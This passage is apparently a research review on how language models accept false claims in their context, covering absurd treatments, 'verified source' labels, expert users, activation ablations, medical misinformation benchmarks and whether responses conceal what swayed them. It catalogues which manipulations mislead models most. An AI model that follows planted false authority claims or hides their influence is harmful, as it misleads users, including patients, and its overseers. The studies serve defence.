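The same pull towards learned knowledge affects models that grade other models' work. In one example, a passage on toothache recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. A model answered yes and repeated the passage's remedies. GPT-4o, as the judge, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. Few people would want a medical chatbot to overlook that danger, but the judge's job was to check the answer against the reference. On 50 examples,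 GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the human graders' agreement with each other was 0.90.

### Absurd treatments in clinical trials

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) found that implausibility gave models almost no protection, even against claims that nobody could believe. Its dataset, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 questions that compare a medical treatment with an alternative, such as a placebo or another drug. Each question comes with reports of the randomized trials that experts used to answer it. The researchers replaced the treatment in both the question and the trials with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a poison. For example, a model might read two trials of a bowling ball or of heroin, then have to judge whether patients' outcomes were higher, lower or no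 different, or answer "uncertain".

Without the trial reports, models answered "uncertain" more often for the substitute treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, they mostly gave the same answer for the substitute as for the original drug. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, replacing the treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. Models responded to poisons and household objects much as they did to made-up words, although they have prior knowledge only of the poisons and objects. In up to 80% of responses about poisons, the written reasoning showed no sign that the model had noticed a problem. Some models noticed a problem but explained it away, including one that decided "SIM card" might refer to a flat, possibly absorbable material.

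Mo and colleagues call their nine models "frontier" models, but five have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the others include GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were cheaper models even when new. The larger models were no more suspicious than the small ones. It is unclear whether today's best models would do better.

The scoring also makes the models look somewhat worse than they were. It counts a match with the original answer as acceptance of the evidence, but 46% of the original answers were "no difference". Someone who distrusted a trial comparing a bowling ball with a placebo might well give that answer too. The low rate of "uncertain" answers and the models' reasoning are better evidence of acceptance than the matches.

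Researchers trained a simple classifier to tell real treatments from everyday objects using the internal activity of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They applied it each time the word "toaster" appeared in a doctored trial. The activity at first resembled that for an object, but after about six mentions it consistently resembled that for a treatment. Inserting "toaster" into random sentences from medical trials did not have this effect, so the medical setting alone wasn't responsible. This was a case study of one word in one model, but it fits the observation that doubts appeared early and then vanished.

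MedCounterFact's questions presuppose the absurd treatment and ask what the studies found, which probably explains much of the gap between its results and ClashEval's. A model that reports the studies' result has answered the literal question correctly. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually stay faithful to the documents they receive, and don't claim to know exactly where that should stop. But a doctor who saw a trial of mustard gas would point out the problem before summarizing it, and the models could have done the same.

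The models also had no rival answer to fall back on. A model that rejects 300 mg of olanzapine can offer the dose it learned in training. It has learned no result for how a SIM card compares with standard care. It has only a sense that the question is ridiculous, which supports answering "uncertain", as the models seldom did, but gives no reason to choose "higher" or "lower". The researchers tried to make two small models more resistant by showing them their own answers from before they saw the trials, or warnings from another model that had checked the evidence for absurdities. Both methods made the models mention the problem more often, but the models still tended to follow the evidence.

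Models sometimes accept absurd claims about things they know well, so the lack of a rival answer can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-14B accepted false capitals for nearly every country in the question-and-answer format. The test by Jeripity Venkata used randomly generated false sentences, including one in which Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, was the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted all but about four of the 450 sentences, but adopted the false answer only 8% of the time when prompted to use its own knowledge.

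Plausibility therefore seems to matter mainly when a model is choosing between two candidate answers. In ClashEval, and in the own-knowledge task of Sun and colleagues, the models already had an answer and at least some tendency to give it, and less believable competing claims were less persuasive. When the prompt's wording leads a model to treat the false statement as a premise, the model isn't choosing between answers, and an absurd premise works about as well as a sensible one. This reading fits the results, but nobody has yet tested it by varying a claim's plausibility and the prompt's wording together on current models. If it is right, filtering out absurd documents would do little for a system that treats whatever it retrieves as given, because the false claims most likely to survive the filter are the believable ones, which mislead models even when they are choosing between answers.

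## Does naming an authority make a false claim more convincing?

Most models are much more likely to accept a false claim when the prompt attributes it to an authority, even if the authority gives no reasons. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models on trivia questions with two answer options. Each question was asked once on its own, once after a note attributing the right answer to a "verified source", and once after a note attributing the wrong answer to that source. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, correctly answered that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus when there was no note, but switched to Saturn when the note named Saturn.

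| Model | Right without a note | Flip rate with the wrong-source note |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 44.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 87.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90% | 62.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75% | 44.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 47% | 82.9% |

The note flipped 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models and almost none in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kumar and Chopra could not extract an answer from nearly a quarter of Gemini's replies, but the share was the same without the note, so the missing answers probably don't hide a large effect. Kumar and Chopra don't know why Gemini is different.

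OLMo-3.1's flip rate is weaker evidence than it seems. The model got 47% of these questions right, and random guessing would get half right, so many of the correct answers it changed were probably lucky guesses. This is much less of a concern for Grok, which got 91% right and still changed seven in eight of its correct answers.

The five open models also saw weaker notes. The weakest was hedged ("One source suggests the answer might be X, not Y"), and the next was assertive ("It is strongly suggested that the answer is X, not Y"). In every model, the hedged note caused the fewest flips and the verified-source note the most. Gemma-4's error rate was 10% with no note. It gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time with the hedged note, 21% with the assertive one, and 66% or 67% with two versions of the verified-source note. Naming the wrong answer therefore had little effect by itself, and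 most of the increase came with the verified source. But the notes differ in how certain they sound as well as in source, and the assertive one names no source.

### Verified sources and expert users

Kumar and Chopra compared the verified source with a user who wrote, "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is [X]." On the same questions, the source raised GPT-OSS's share of wrong answers by 79 percentage points and the user raised it by 21. For Grok, the increases were 80 points and 1 point. GPT-5.4's share rose by 35 points with the source and fell by 3 with the user. The gap was much smaller in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both.

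These results are a good reason to distinguish source deference, a model's tendency to adopt what an outside source asserts, from sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that a response is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards it, and the answer gets worse as a result. A model that repeats an error from a retrieved page doesn't meet the first condition, because the user may have no opinion about the answer. A developer who tested Grok only with mistaken users would wrongly conclude that it is very hard to mislead.

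An earlier study found almost the opposite pattern. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small models a user's wrong opinion on exam questions, and the models agreed with it 64% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor changed a model's rate by at most 4.4 points. The same opinion had less effect when the prompt attributed it to other people ("They believe...") than when the user expressed it directly. The user's opinion seems to have swayed those models regardless of the user's credentials. Developers have since trained models not to agree with users too readily, which may be why newer models resist users but still follow sources, though neither study tests that explanation.

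The source and user prompts also differ in more than who makes the claim. The user's version is hedged ("pretty sure") and comes after the question, while the source's note is unhedged and comes before it. The user also vouches for their own expertise, whereas "verified" implies that somebody else has checked. Kumar and Chopra also tested more closely matched wording, in which the prompt identified the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, then quoted the same statement. The gap between source and user was 50 points in GPT-OSS, compared with 87 points for a more natural wording. Attribution therefore matters even when the claim is worded identically, but differences in wording probably account for a good part of the original gap.

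### Are these two behaviors separate inside the model?

Kumar and Chopra next examined the open models' internal activity. Each layer of a model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The researchers averaged the activations for wrong-source prompts and subtracted the average for neutral prompts, which gave them a direction they call the source direction. They found a user direction in the same way, from prompts in which the user endorsed the wrong answer.

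They then removed one direction at a time while the model processed a prompt:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Here h is the original set of activations, v is the direction (scaled to length 1), and h · v measures how far h extends along v. With only two coordinates, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activations (3, 4) would leave (0, 4). The prompt stays the same, so any change in the answer comes from the change in the activations.

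If a single process handled both kinds of endorsement, removing either direction should reduce both behaviors about equally. The table shows how much each removal raised or lowered the rate at which the model gave the endorsed wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Source direction removed: source's claim / user's claim | User direction removed: source's claim / user's claim |
|---|---|---|
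| Qwen3.5 | −70 / −17 | −11 / −42 |
| GPT-OSS | −78 / +8 | −9 / −16 |
| OLMo-3.1 | −64 / −37 | 0 / −34 |

Removing each direction mostly affected the behavior it came from, which is good evidence that the two are at least partly separate. The separation is clearest in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did, so the source direction seems to affect both behaviors in that model.

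The large difference between the two removals is surprising because the directions are nearly parallel. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.90 and 0.995. In GPT-OSS the angle between them is less than six degrees, so removing the user direction also removes about 90% of any activity along the source direction. Yet removing the user direction reduced deference to the source by only 9 points, compared with 78 for removing the source direction. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents that someone has endorsed an answer, and that a small remainder represents who did. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not isolate the shared part to test it.

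A second experiment supports the separation more directly. The researchers measured how activations over the words of the endorsement differed between source and user prompts, and removed the part the two had in common. They then used the remainder to push the activations for a source's claim towards those for a user's claim. On 512 new questions, this closed 55% to 61% of the gap between source and user in Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1. Pushing the other way made the models follow the user more. The effect held for three wordings and for endorsements placed before or after the question. However, the prompts contrasted a *verified expert* source with a user, so the push may have changed how credible the speaker seemed as well as who the speaker was.

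The method failed in two models. In OLMo-2, removing a control direction for the model's ordinary role as an assistant reduced deference to the source by 70 points, slightly more than removing the source direction did. Kumar and Chopra therefore leave OLMo-2 out of their causal conclusion. In Gemma-4, they used a more general authority direction, calculated from correct and wrong endorsements together. It tracked the presence and strength of an endorsement, but adding or removing it hardly changed the model's answers. Gemma-4 evidently uses one mechanism to represent an endorsement and another to determine whether its answer follows that endorsement. Perhaps no single direction can capture the second mechanism.

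In the other four open models, removing the authority direction made wrong sources less persuasive. Qwen3.5's rate of wrong answers on trivia fell from 43% to 5%, and the other three models' rates fell by 16 to 30 points. A standard method for reducing sycophancy, which the researchers tuned separately for three of the models, lowered deference to sources by only 3 to 17 points. The researchers did not check whether models could still benefit from correct sources after the removal. A model that no longer registers endorsements might ignore correct sources along with wrong ones.

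Another study casts some doubt on the idea of a general authority direction. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models medical exam questions with a physician's wrong answer attached. For each question, they recorded how the physician's hint changed the activations in a late layer. Adding this change to the activations for the same question without the hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips the hint had caused. Adding the average change across all questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random direction.

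The two findings may be compatible. The physician endorsed different letters on different questions, and by a late layer the activations probably encode the letter the model is about to output. The change for a single question would then encode the wrong answer itself, while averaging over many questions would cancel the letters out. If so, the successful version is weaker evidence about authority than it appears. Kumar and Chopra, by contrast, asked for answers in words, and in Qwen3.5 they removed the source direction at a very early layer.

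### Does a higher rank persuade more?

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, each followed by a line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B." They used four levels of expertise in each subject, which in medicine ran from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. Each person endorsed the right answer in one version and a wrong answer in another.

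Their clearest example is a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which answered 54% of medical licensing questions correctly unaided. Its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, and by 36 points when a physician did. When the endorsed answer was correct, a physician's endorsement raised accuracy by 38 points, but a first-year student's lowered it by 13. Two Gemma models also did worse when the student was right, and slightly better when the student was wrong. The models may have treated a beginner's opinion as a sign that an answer was wrong.

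The researchers also found that a physician's wrong endorsement made DeepSeek-R1 more confident. They measured confidence using entropy, which falls as a model concentrates its probability on one answer. Entropy fell by 0.26 after the wrong endorsement and by 0.62 after a correct one. The rise in confidence is consistent with the model treating the physician's word as good evidence. The larger rise when the physician was right suggests that the model's own knowledge still had some influence. These figures are averages over all questions, including those on which the model kept the right answer, so they don't directly measure confidence in the wrong answers.

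Some of the other models fit the pattern less well. On algebra, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 11 points higher when a professor endorsed a wrong answer than when nobody endorsed anything, which makes sense only if its unaided score understated its ability. That score was 30% with five options, and Phi-4's was 18%, which is below chance. The researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the models write anything, so the reasoning models couldn't reason before answering. Their finding that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others therefore doesn't show whether reasoning would have helped.

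### Invented sources in medical conversations

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested whether made-up citations help a user mislead a model about medicine in *Why LLMs Give In*. They gave five open models 500 medical questions and a false claim about each. The user offered no source, cited an invented journal article, or appealed to an expert consensus based on invented guidelines. The user made the claim either with the question or after the model had answered correctly. The table shows how often the models gave in.

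| When the user made the false claim | No source | One invented article | Invented guidelines and consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the question | 1.99% | 2.53% | 3.08% |
| After a correct answer | 8.69% | 6.63% | 5.67% |

On average, invented sources made the claim slightly more persuasive when it came with the question, but less persuasive when it came as a challenge. The models differed considerably. A single invented article cut the success rate of a challenge from 14.8% to 4.6% in Mistral-Small, but raised it from 7.9% to 12.6% in Qwen2.5-72B. Ping and colleagues call their last condition "multiple" sources, but it replaces the article with guidelines and a consensus, so it changes the kind of authority as well as the number of sources.

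The reasoning that two of the models wrote before answering suggests why a citation might backfire. When the user cited invented sources in a challenge, 24% of the sentences in this reasoning assessed the user and the evidence, compared with 18% when everything arrived at once. Qwen3-235B, for example, identified a citation in a challenge as implausible and kept its answer, but when the same citation came with the question, it accepted the article and invented an author and a study method for it. One plausible explanation is that a citation gives a model specific details to question, which "According to the verified source" does not. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

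The user's job mattered too. Challenges succeeded 9.0% of the time for physicians, 8.2% for medical students, 5.8% for nurses and 5.1% for laypeople. Expertise doesn't easily explain why medical students succeeded so much more often than nurses.

All these rates are far below those in the trivia experiment. Here, the false claims contradicted verified medical answers, the prompts didn't list a wrong answer as one of two options, and the models could explain themselves at length. The largest GPT-OSS model accepted the false claim less than 1% of the time, whereas the smaller one gave up 65% of its correct trivia answers. The larger model also judged all the responses, including its own, although its judgments agreed well with human raters'. The trivia figures are better evidence that attribution can have a large effect than of how often a model will be misled in practice. Even within the trivia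 experiment, moving the endorsement from a note into a retrieved document cut Qwen3.5's wrong answers from 85% to 41%.

### Is it a mistake to defer?

Kumar and Chopra describe what they found as a vulnerability, and Mammen and colleagues call it a bias. But the word of a physician or a verified source *is* evidence, and a model that ignored it would often do worse. The results for DeepSeek-R1 let us calculate how much worse. Its accuracy on the medical questions was 54.3% unaided, 92.4% when a physician endorsed the right answer and 18.7% when a physician endorsed a wrong one. If physicians are right a fraction p of the time, its overall accuracy is

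92.4% × p + 18.7% × (1 − p)

This exceeds 54.3% when p is above about 48%. If physicians were right 80% of the time, the model's current level of deference to them would raise its accuracy to 78%. This assumes that physicians are no more likely to err on the questions the model finds hard. Deference looks very harmful in the experiment because half of the endorsements are wrong by design, and the striking results come from that half. For this model on these questions, deferring to physicians and mostly discounting first-year students is a sensible policy.

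Grok and GPT-5.4 are harder to defend in the trivia experiment, since they were right more than 90% of the time without help. When a model and a source give different answers to a two-option question and their errors are independent, the source is more likely to be right only if it is more accurate than the model. GPT-5.4 would therefore gain by always following a source only if the source were over 92% accurate. Someone might reasonably assume that a verified source is that accurate, but whether a model should follow it on a given question still depends on how sure the model is of its own answer. A source that is right 95% of the time should overturn an answer the model is 80% sure of, but not one it is 99.5% sure of.

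Kumar and Chopra did not record how sure the models were, so their flip rates mix reasonable updates with gullible ones. Some flips look gullible. Qwen3.5 changed the third color of the Hungarian flag from green to blue, and OLMo-3.1 moved Barack Obama's birth from 1961 to 1959. A model that has seen these facts thousands of times in training should need more than an unnamed source to give them up. Some models may also have taken the note as an answer key and given the answer they thought was expected, in which case the flips show little about what the models found credible.

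### A track record or a word?

A model could learn from its training text that claims described as verified are usually true. It would then treat "verified" as a cue for reliability, and a good model would adjust its trust when the cue stopped being informative. Alternatively, the word could make models compliant regardless of how reliable the source was. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, argue that training can produce the first kind of behavior. The wrong-source experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it never changes how reliable the verified source is.

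One way to separate them is to replace the label with a track record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 scenarios in which models had to judge between conflicting reports. In one test, two sources disagreed, and later checks had confirmed seven of one source's eight earlier reports but only four of the other's eight. Taken at face value, these records make the better source's answer seven times as likely to be right. The researchers then swapped the records and changed nothing else. A model that goes by the record should switch answers, giving a swap effect of 100 points. The effect would be 0 for a model that ignores the record.

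Nearly all of the stronger models could identify which source had the better record, but they differed in how much it affected their choices. The swap effect was 100 points for GPT-6 Sol, 88 for Kimi-K2.6, 73 for Grok 4.3, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for GPT-5.4 and 0 for Qwen3.8-27B, even though Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time.

Models can also do better than they do by default. Restating the relevant facts just before the decision raised the effect in Qwen3.5-27B from 1 point to 26, and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. The effect in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 point throughout, although the same rule made that model respond more to whether reports came from independent evidence.

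Across several of these studies, GPT-5.4 seems to respond more to how a source is labeled than to evidence of its reliability. It gave up 45% of its correct answers when the false claim was attributed to a "verified source", and in Ravikiran and Vohra's audit, "subject expert" influenced it more than any other attribution. Yet neither a stated accuracy of 90% nor a better track record had much effect. The comparison is indirect because the tasks differ, and a model may have good reason to doubt a percentage it can't check. But the track records in Zhang's scenarios were part of the given facts, and GPT-5.4 could identify the better one every time. GPT-6 Sol did use the records, though nobody has yet reported how it responds to a false claim from a "verified source".

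Some evidence also suggests that the effect isn't tied to particular words. Mammen and colleagues presented the same correct answers in the styles of people of different ranks, without naming the ranks, and calculated the direction that separated the activations for expert-sounding answers from those for novice-sounding ones. Subtracting this direction made models less likely to follow a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer, even though the endorsement was a label with no expert-sounding prose. The models seem to have a broader representation of expertise that both labels and style can activate. However, the researchers report no comparison with a random direction, so some of the improvement could come from disturbing the model in general.

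Familiar names may work differently from generic titles. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) had seven vision-language models, which process images as well as text, rate the credibility of news pages. In some models, a page's brand or web domain affected the rating more than whether its content was well sourced, while a generic attribution to an authority generally had no significant effect. The effect of brand and domain seems to reflect learned knowledge about particular outlets. But a model that rates a source as credible won't necessarily rely on it when answering. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models given two news sites changed their answers in favor of the more reliable one barely more often than chance.

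A direct test would combine these approaches by showing a model a series of claims marked "verified", telling it afterwards which were true, and varying the share of true ones from 20% to 95%. If the model uses the label as a cue for reliability, its flip rate should fall when verified claims keep turning out false, and a made-up label with a good record should become just as persuasive. The model should also flip less often on questions where it was more confident in its own answer. If the model is responding to the word itself, which anyone can type, the flip rate should stay high whatever the record. None of these studies ran that test, so the flip rates alone can't show how much of the deference to "verified" sources comes from the label's learned reliability and how much comes from the word itself.

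## Do details and supporting evidence help a false claim?

Someone who wants a model to accept the false claim that a drug is unsafe for people with kidney disease could make the claim more specific by stating the level of kidney function below which the drug becomes dangerous. They could also add supporting evidence by describing a trial in which the drug harmed patients, even if the trial never took place. Or they could write three paragraphs instead of one sentence, which may add only length. Experiments often change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which one mattered.

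Details and supporting evidence should affect a careful reader differently. A specific claim can't be more probable than a vaguer claim that follows from it. For example, if a drug is dangerous below an exact level of kidney function, it is dangerous for some people with kidney disease, but the vaguer claim could be true even if the exact level is wrong. Precision can still make a source look well informed, because people who give exact figures have often looked them up. It also gives a reader who knows the subject something to check. Supporting evidence should raise belief in a claim to the extent that the reader trusts the evidence, and length alone should not raise it.

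Length alone changes models' answers, though not in a consistent direction, as happened with the filler text in *Memory vs. Context?*. Adding a citation changes a text's style as well as its evidence, and *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) found that a scientific style made falsehoods more misleading on simple factual questions.

### False rules in medical questions

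*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of false medical claim. Its 10,932 multiple-choice questions came from five existing collections, and most were exam questions. A Google model wrote a false sentence supporting each wrong option. In the main test, the model being tested saw a question with one of these sentences.

The sentences had five kinds of content: an invented exception to the usual treatment (such as a reason not to give a drug), a false numerical threshold, a reversed relationship or sequence, a misinterpretation of one of the patient's symptoms or characteristics, or a striking but irrelevant detail. Each sentence was presented as a plain statement with no source, as something the patient believed, or as coming from an authority such as a guideline or hospital protocol.

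The researchers tested seven models, four of them at two reasoning settings, for 11 configurations in total. Adding the false sentence lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%, with a flip rate of 51.5%. Most flips were to the option the false sentence supported. A model's accuracy without the false sentence poorly predicted its resistance. Gemini 3.1 Pro at its higher setting answered 83.5% of the questions correctly, then abandoned 65.0% of those answers, while GPT-5.4 at its higher setting answered 81.3% correctly and abandoned 36.1%.

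Invented exceptions and false thresholds had the highest flip rates, and irrelevant details had by far the lowest. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the most damaging claims fabricate the rules that decide a case. But the kinds of content also differed in provenance. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, counted the combinations of content and provenance in 8,627 of the questions and found that 787 of the 952 irrelevant details came from patients. Patients' claims rarely persuaded the models, whatever their content. The last column of the table shows the flip rate each kind of content would have if only provenance mattered, calculated from those counts and the average flip rate for each provenance.

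| What the false sentence does | Flip rate | Share attributed to patients | Flip rate expected from provenance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents an exception | 64.1% | 21% | 58% |
| States a false threshold | 60.9% | 24% | 56% |
| Reverses a relationship or sequence | 53.4% | 29% | 53% |
| Misinterprets a symptom or characteristic | 50.4% | 29% | 53% |
| Adds an irrelevant detail | 20.9% | 83% | 27% |

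Provenance alone would account for about 31 points of the 43-point gap between invented exceptions and irrelevant details. This estimate is rough because it uses average rates and leaves out a fifth of the questions. Still, invented exceptions and false thresholds probably had only a modest advantage over the other kinds of content.

That advantage may also have little to do with specificity. An irrelevant detail can be just as specific as a threshold, as in one printed example that blames a patient's kidney injury on a recent dose of a particular type of contrast dye. A threshold or exception differs because it supplies a rule that would settle the question if it were true.

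### Why plain statements work almost as well as authority

The effect of a claim's source is much better established. Claims from patients flipped 18.5% of right answers, compared with 65.2% for plain statements and 69.5% for claims from authorities. Differences in content would account for only about 10 points of the gap between patients and the other two. Zhou and colleagues also changed the source of the claims in a 600-item sample while keeping the kind of false content the same. In this sample, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 16% of its right answers when the claim came from a patient, 83% when it had no source and 88% when it came from an authority.

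Plain statements worked almost as well as authority, which is surprising given the results with trivia questions. Both experiments tested Gemma-4-26B. In Kumar and Chopra's trivia experiment, an assertive note with no source misled it far less often than a note from a "verified source". In MedMisBench, plain statements flipped 73% of its right answers, and authority flipped 81%. For both settings of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the higher setting of GPT-5.4, plain statements worked slightly better than authority.

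The wording may explain the difference. The trivia note began "It is strongly suggested that", which sounds like somebody's opinion. A plain medical statement placed with an exam question can look like part of the question. Readers are normally supposed to accept the facts in an exam question, so the statement would then have the implied authority of whoever wrote the exam. Some of the plain statements also appealed to authority explicitly, including a printed example that begins "Guidelines prefer".

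Some flips may not have been mistakes. Zhou and colleagues had a panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers review 89 of the items. The panel judged the added sentence clearly false in 73% of them and the original answer still clearly best in 84%. It also rated a model's response to each item, and judged that 34 of the 89 responses (38%) were wrong, relied on the false claim and could have caused serious harm. This is not the overall rate of dangerous answers, because the sample seems to consist mainly of cases in which the model had been misled. The share rose to 45% when items whose added sentence wasn't clearly false were left out, so those items don't explain the harm.

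### What happens when a true statement is present too?

In a second version of the test, the prompt contained a sentence for every option, including a true one supporting the right answer. The flip rate fell from 51.5% to 18.7%, and average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added sentences.

The true statement may explain only part of the result. When every option has a sentence in its favor, the sentences contradict one another and their effects partly cancel. A model that gave them all equal weight could reasonably fall back on its own answer. Separating the two explanations would have required another version with all the false sentences and no true one.

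Some of the improvement must come from the true statement, though, because cancellation can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. On a set of expert-level questions, average accuracy rose from 48.7% with no added sentences to 56.3% with a sentence for every option. The models must sometimes have identified the true statement when they couldn't have produced the answer without it.

Supplying several conflicting sources protected some models much better than others. GPT-5.4 at its higher setting lost only 4.2% of its right answers in this version, and its overall accuracy rose. MedGemma, a Google model trained for medicine, lost 52.0%, and its accuracy fell from 49.7% to 36.7%.

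### A bare assertion beats an invented fact

Linzmayer and Elhadad used the same false sentences to test whether a model needs a reason to accept a false claim. For each of the 8,627 questions, they wrote a second sentence that only named the wrong option, such as "The correct answer is D." They kept the source the same, so if the original sentence cited a guideline, the new one attributed the answer D to that guideline. The table shows how often each model chose the targeted wrong option.

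| Model | No added sentence | Invented medical fact | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% |

The bare assertion was more persuasive by about 10, 20 and 27 percentage points. It was also more persuasive when both sentences pointed to the right answer, but by only 2 to 4 points, because either kind of true sentence brought every model to at least 88%.

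Linzmayer and Elhadad call the invented facts "evidence", but they are single, unsupported sentences, such as the claim that a certain part of the liver drains through the left bile duct. Unlike a sentence that asserts an answer, an invented fact is a premise from which the model has to work out the answer, and the claim can also fail at that extra step. If a model assigns an invented fact a 70% chance of being true, and a 70% chance that the fact would make option D right, the fact leads it to D only 49% of the time, compared with 70% for an equally trusted statement that D is correct.

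A model can also check an invented fact against its medical knowledge, whereas "The correct answer is D" contains nothing to check except the answer itself. The results fit this explanation. Without an added sentence, GPT-5.4 answered 78% of questions correctly and the small DeepSeek model 47%. GPT-5.4 followed invented facts two-thirds less often than the DeepSeek model did, but bare assertions only one-third less often. It was also hardest to mislead with invented facts on the question set where its unaided accuracy was highest, at 90%. On that set it followed the invented fact 13% of the time and the bare assertion 43% of the time.

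GPT-5.4 evidently took the speaker into account rather than simply copying any answer letter it saw. The bare assertion raised its rate of choosing the wrong option by only 4 points when it came from a patient, compared with 53 points when it had no source and 71 points when it came from an authority.

No version in the experiment contained both an assertion and evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that evidence weakens an assertion. Saying that the answer is D and giving an invented reason might work better than doing either alone, or the reason might give the model grounds for doubt. Ping and colleagues found some signs of the second effect when users cited invented articles in a challenge.

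Comparisons within this experiment are also more trustworthy than its absolute flip rates. The invented facts flipped 19.3% of GPT-5.4's right answers, but in MedMisBench about 37% flipped for the same model at the same reasoning setting on the same three question sets. The most obvious explanation is that Linzmayer and Elhadad used a different prompt. Random variation also affects the rates. When they reran the DeepSeek model on a sample of questions without any false sentence, 20.5% of its right answers changed, though only 5.2% changed to the targeted option.

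### Which kind of influence is easier to see?

Users may want to know whether something in the context swayed a model's response. For 1,153 questions with unattributed claims, Linzmayer and Elhadad had another model check whether each response mentioned the false sentence. Responses left it out 73% to 93% of the time when it was a bare assertion and 10% to 54% of the time when it was an invented fact. In the two models whose written reasoning was available, the reasoning mentioned the false sentence much more often than the responses did, at least 81% of the time.

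Part of this difference comes from how the researchers defined a mention. A response that repeated an invented fact counted as mentioning it, even if it presented the fact as the model's own knowledge. A response that repeated an asserted answer counted only if it also referred to the suggestion. A misled model will naturally repeat the invented fact as its reason, but an assertion contains no reason for it to repeat. Stating the false fact with confidence also does little to warn the user that it came from an unreliable source.

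When a response doesn't mention the false claim, the chance that it adopted the wrong answer also depends on the kind of claim. Of the responses that didn't mention a bare assertion, 61% to 88% had adopted the wrong answer, compared with only 2% to 15% of those that didn't mention an invented fact, so models that left out the fact had usually not relied on it.

The researchers then tried to find out when a false sentence takes effect. They selected 40 pieces of reasoning in which the small DeepSeek model reached the targeted wrong answer without mentioning the false sentence that had suggested it. Half came from prompts with an invented fact and half from prompts with a bare assertion. They cut each piece off at various points, appended the part before the cut to a copy of the question without the false sentence, and had the model finish 30 times. If the model still tended towards the wrong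 answer, the false sentence must already have influenced the reasoning before the cut.

The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about 35% of the way through the reasoning with an invented fact, and 72% of the way through with a bare assertion. This makes sense if an invented fact changes how the model interprets the case, while an assertion changes which option it settles on. But the late rise with assertions may just show that the model often doesn't settle on an answer until near the end of its reasoning. Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that they had no comparison with ordinary reasoning. These 40 cases also may not be typical, because it is unusual for the reasoning never to mention the false sentence.

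The researchers also tested whether a weaker model could detect that something other than the clinical evidence had steered an answer. With false alarms limited to 5%, it caught 78% of the misled decisions when it read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but at most 32% when it read any model's response. These were its best results, and they came from instructions that the researchers had based partly on the same data. OpenAI does not show users GPT-5.4's full reasoning, so they would have to rely on its response, which is less informative.

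### When evidence makes a large difference

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion about evidence in *The Facade of Truth*, a study of invented news. They created a test called MisBelief from real news articles on health, sports, technology and other subjects. GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 false claims, of which a third were obvious falsehoods, a third mixed truth with invention, and a third were subtle distortions. It also wrote supporting evidence for each claim and revised this evidence to make it more credible and harder to disprove. Six models, one of them in two modes, then rated how far they believed each claim, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table averages the seven sets of ratings.

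| Claim | No evidence | First-draft evidence | Evidence after one revision | Evidence after three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious falsehood | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Mixture | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Subtle distortion | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

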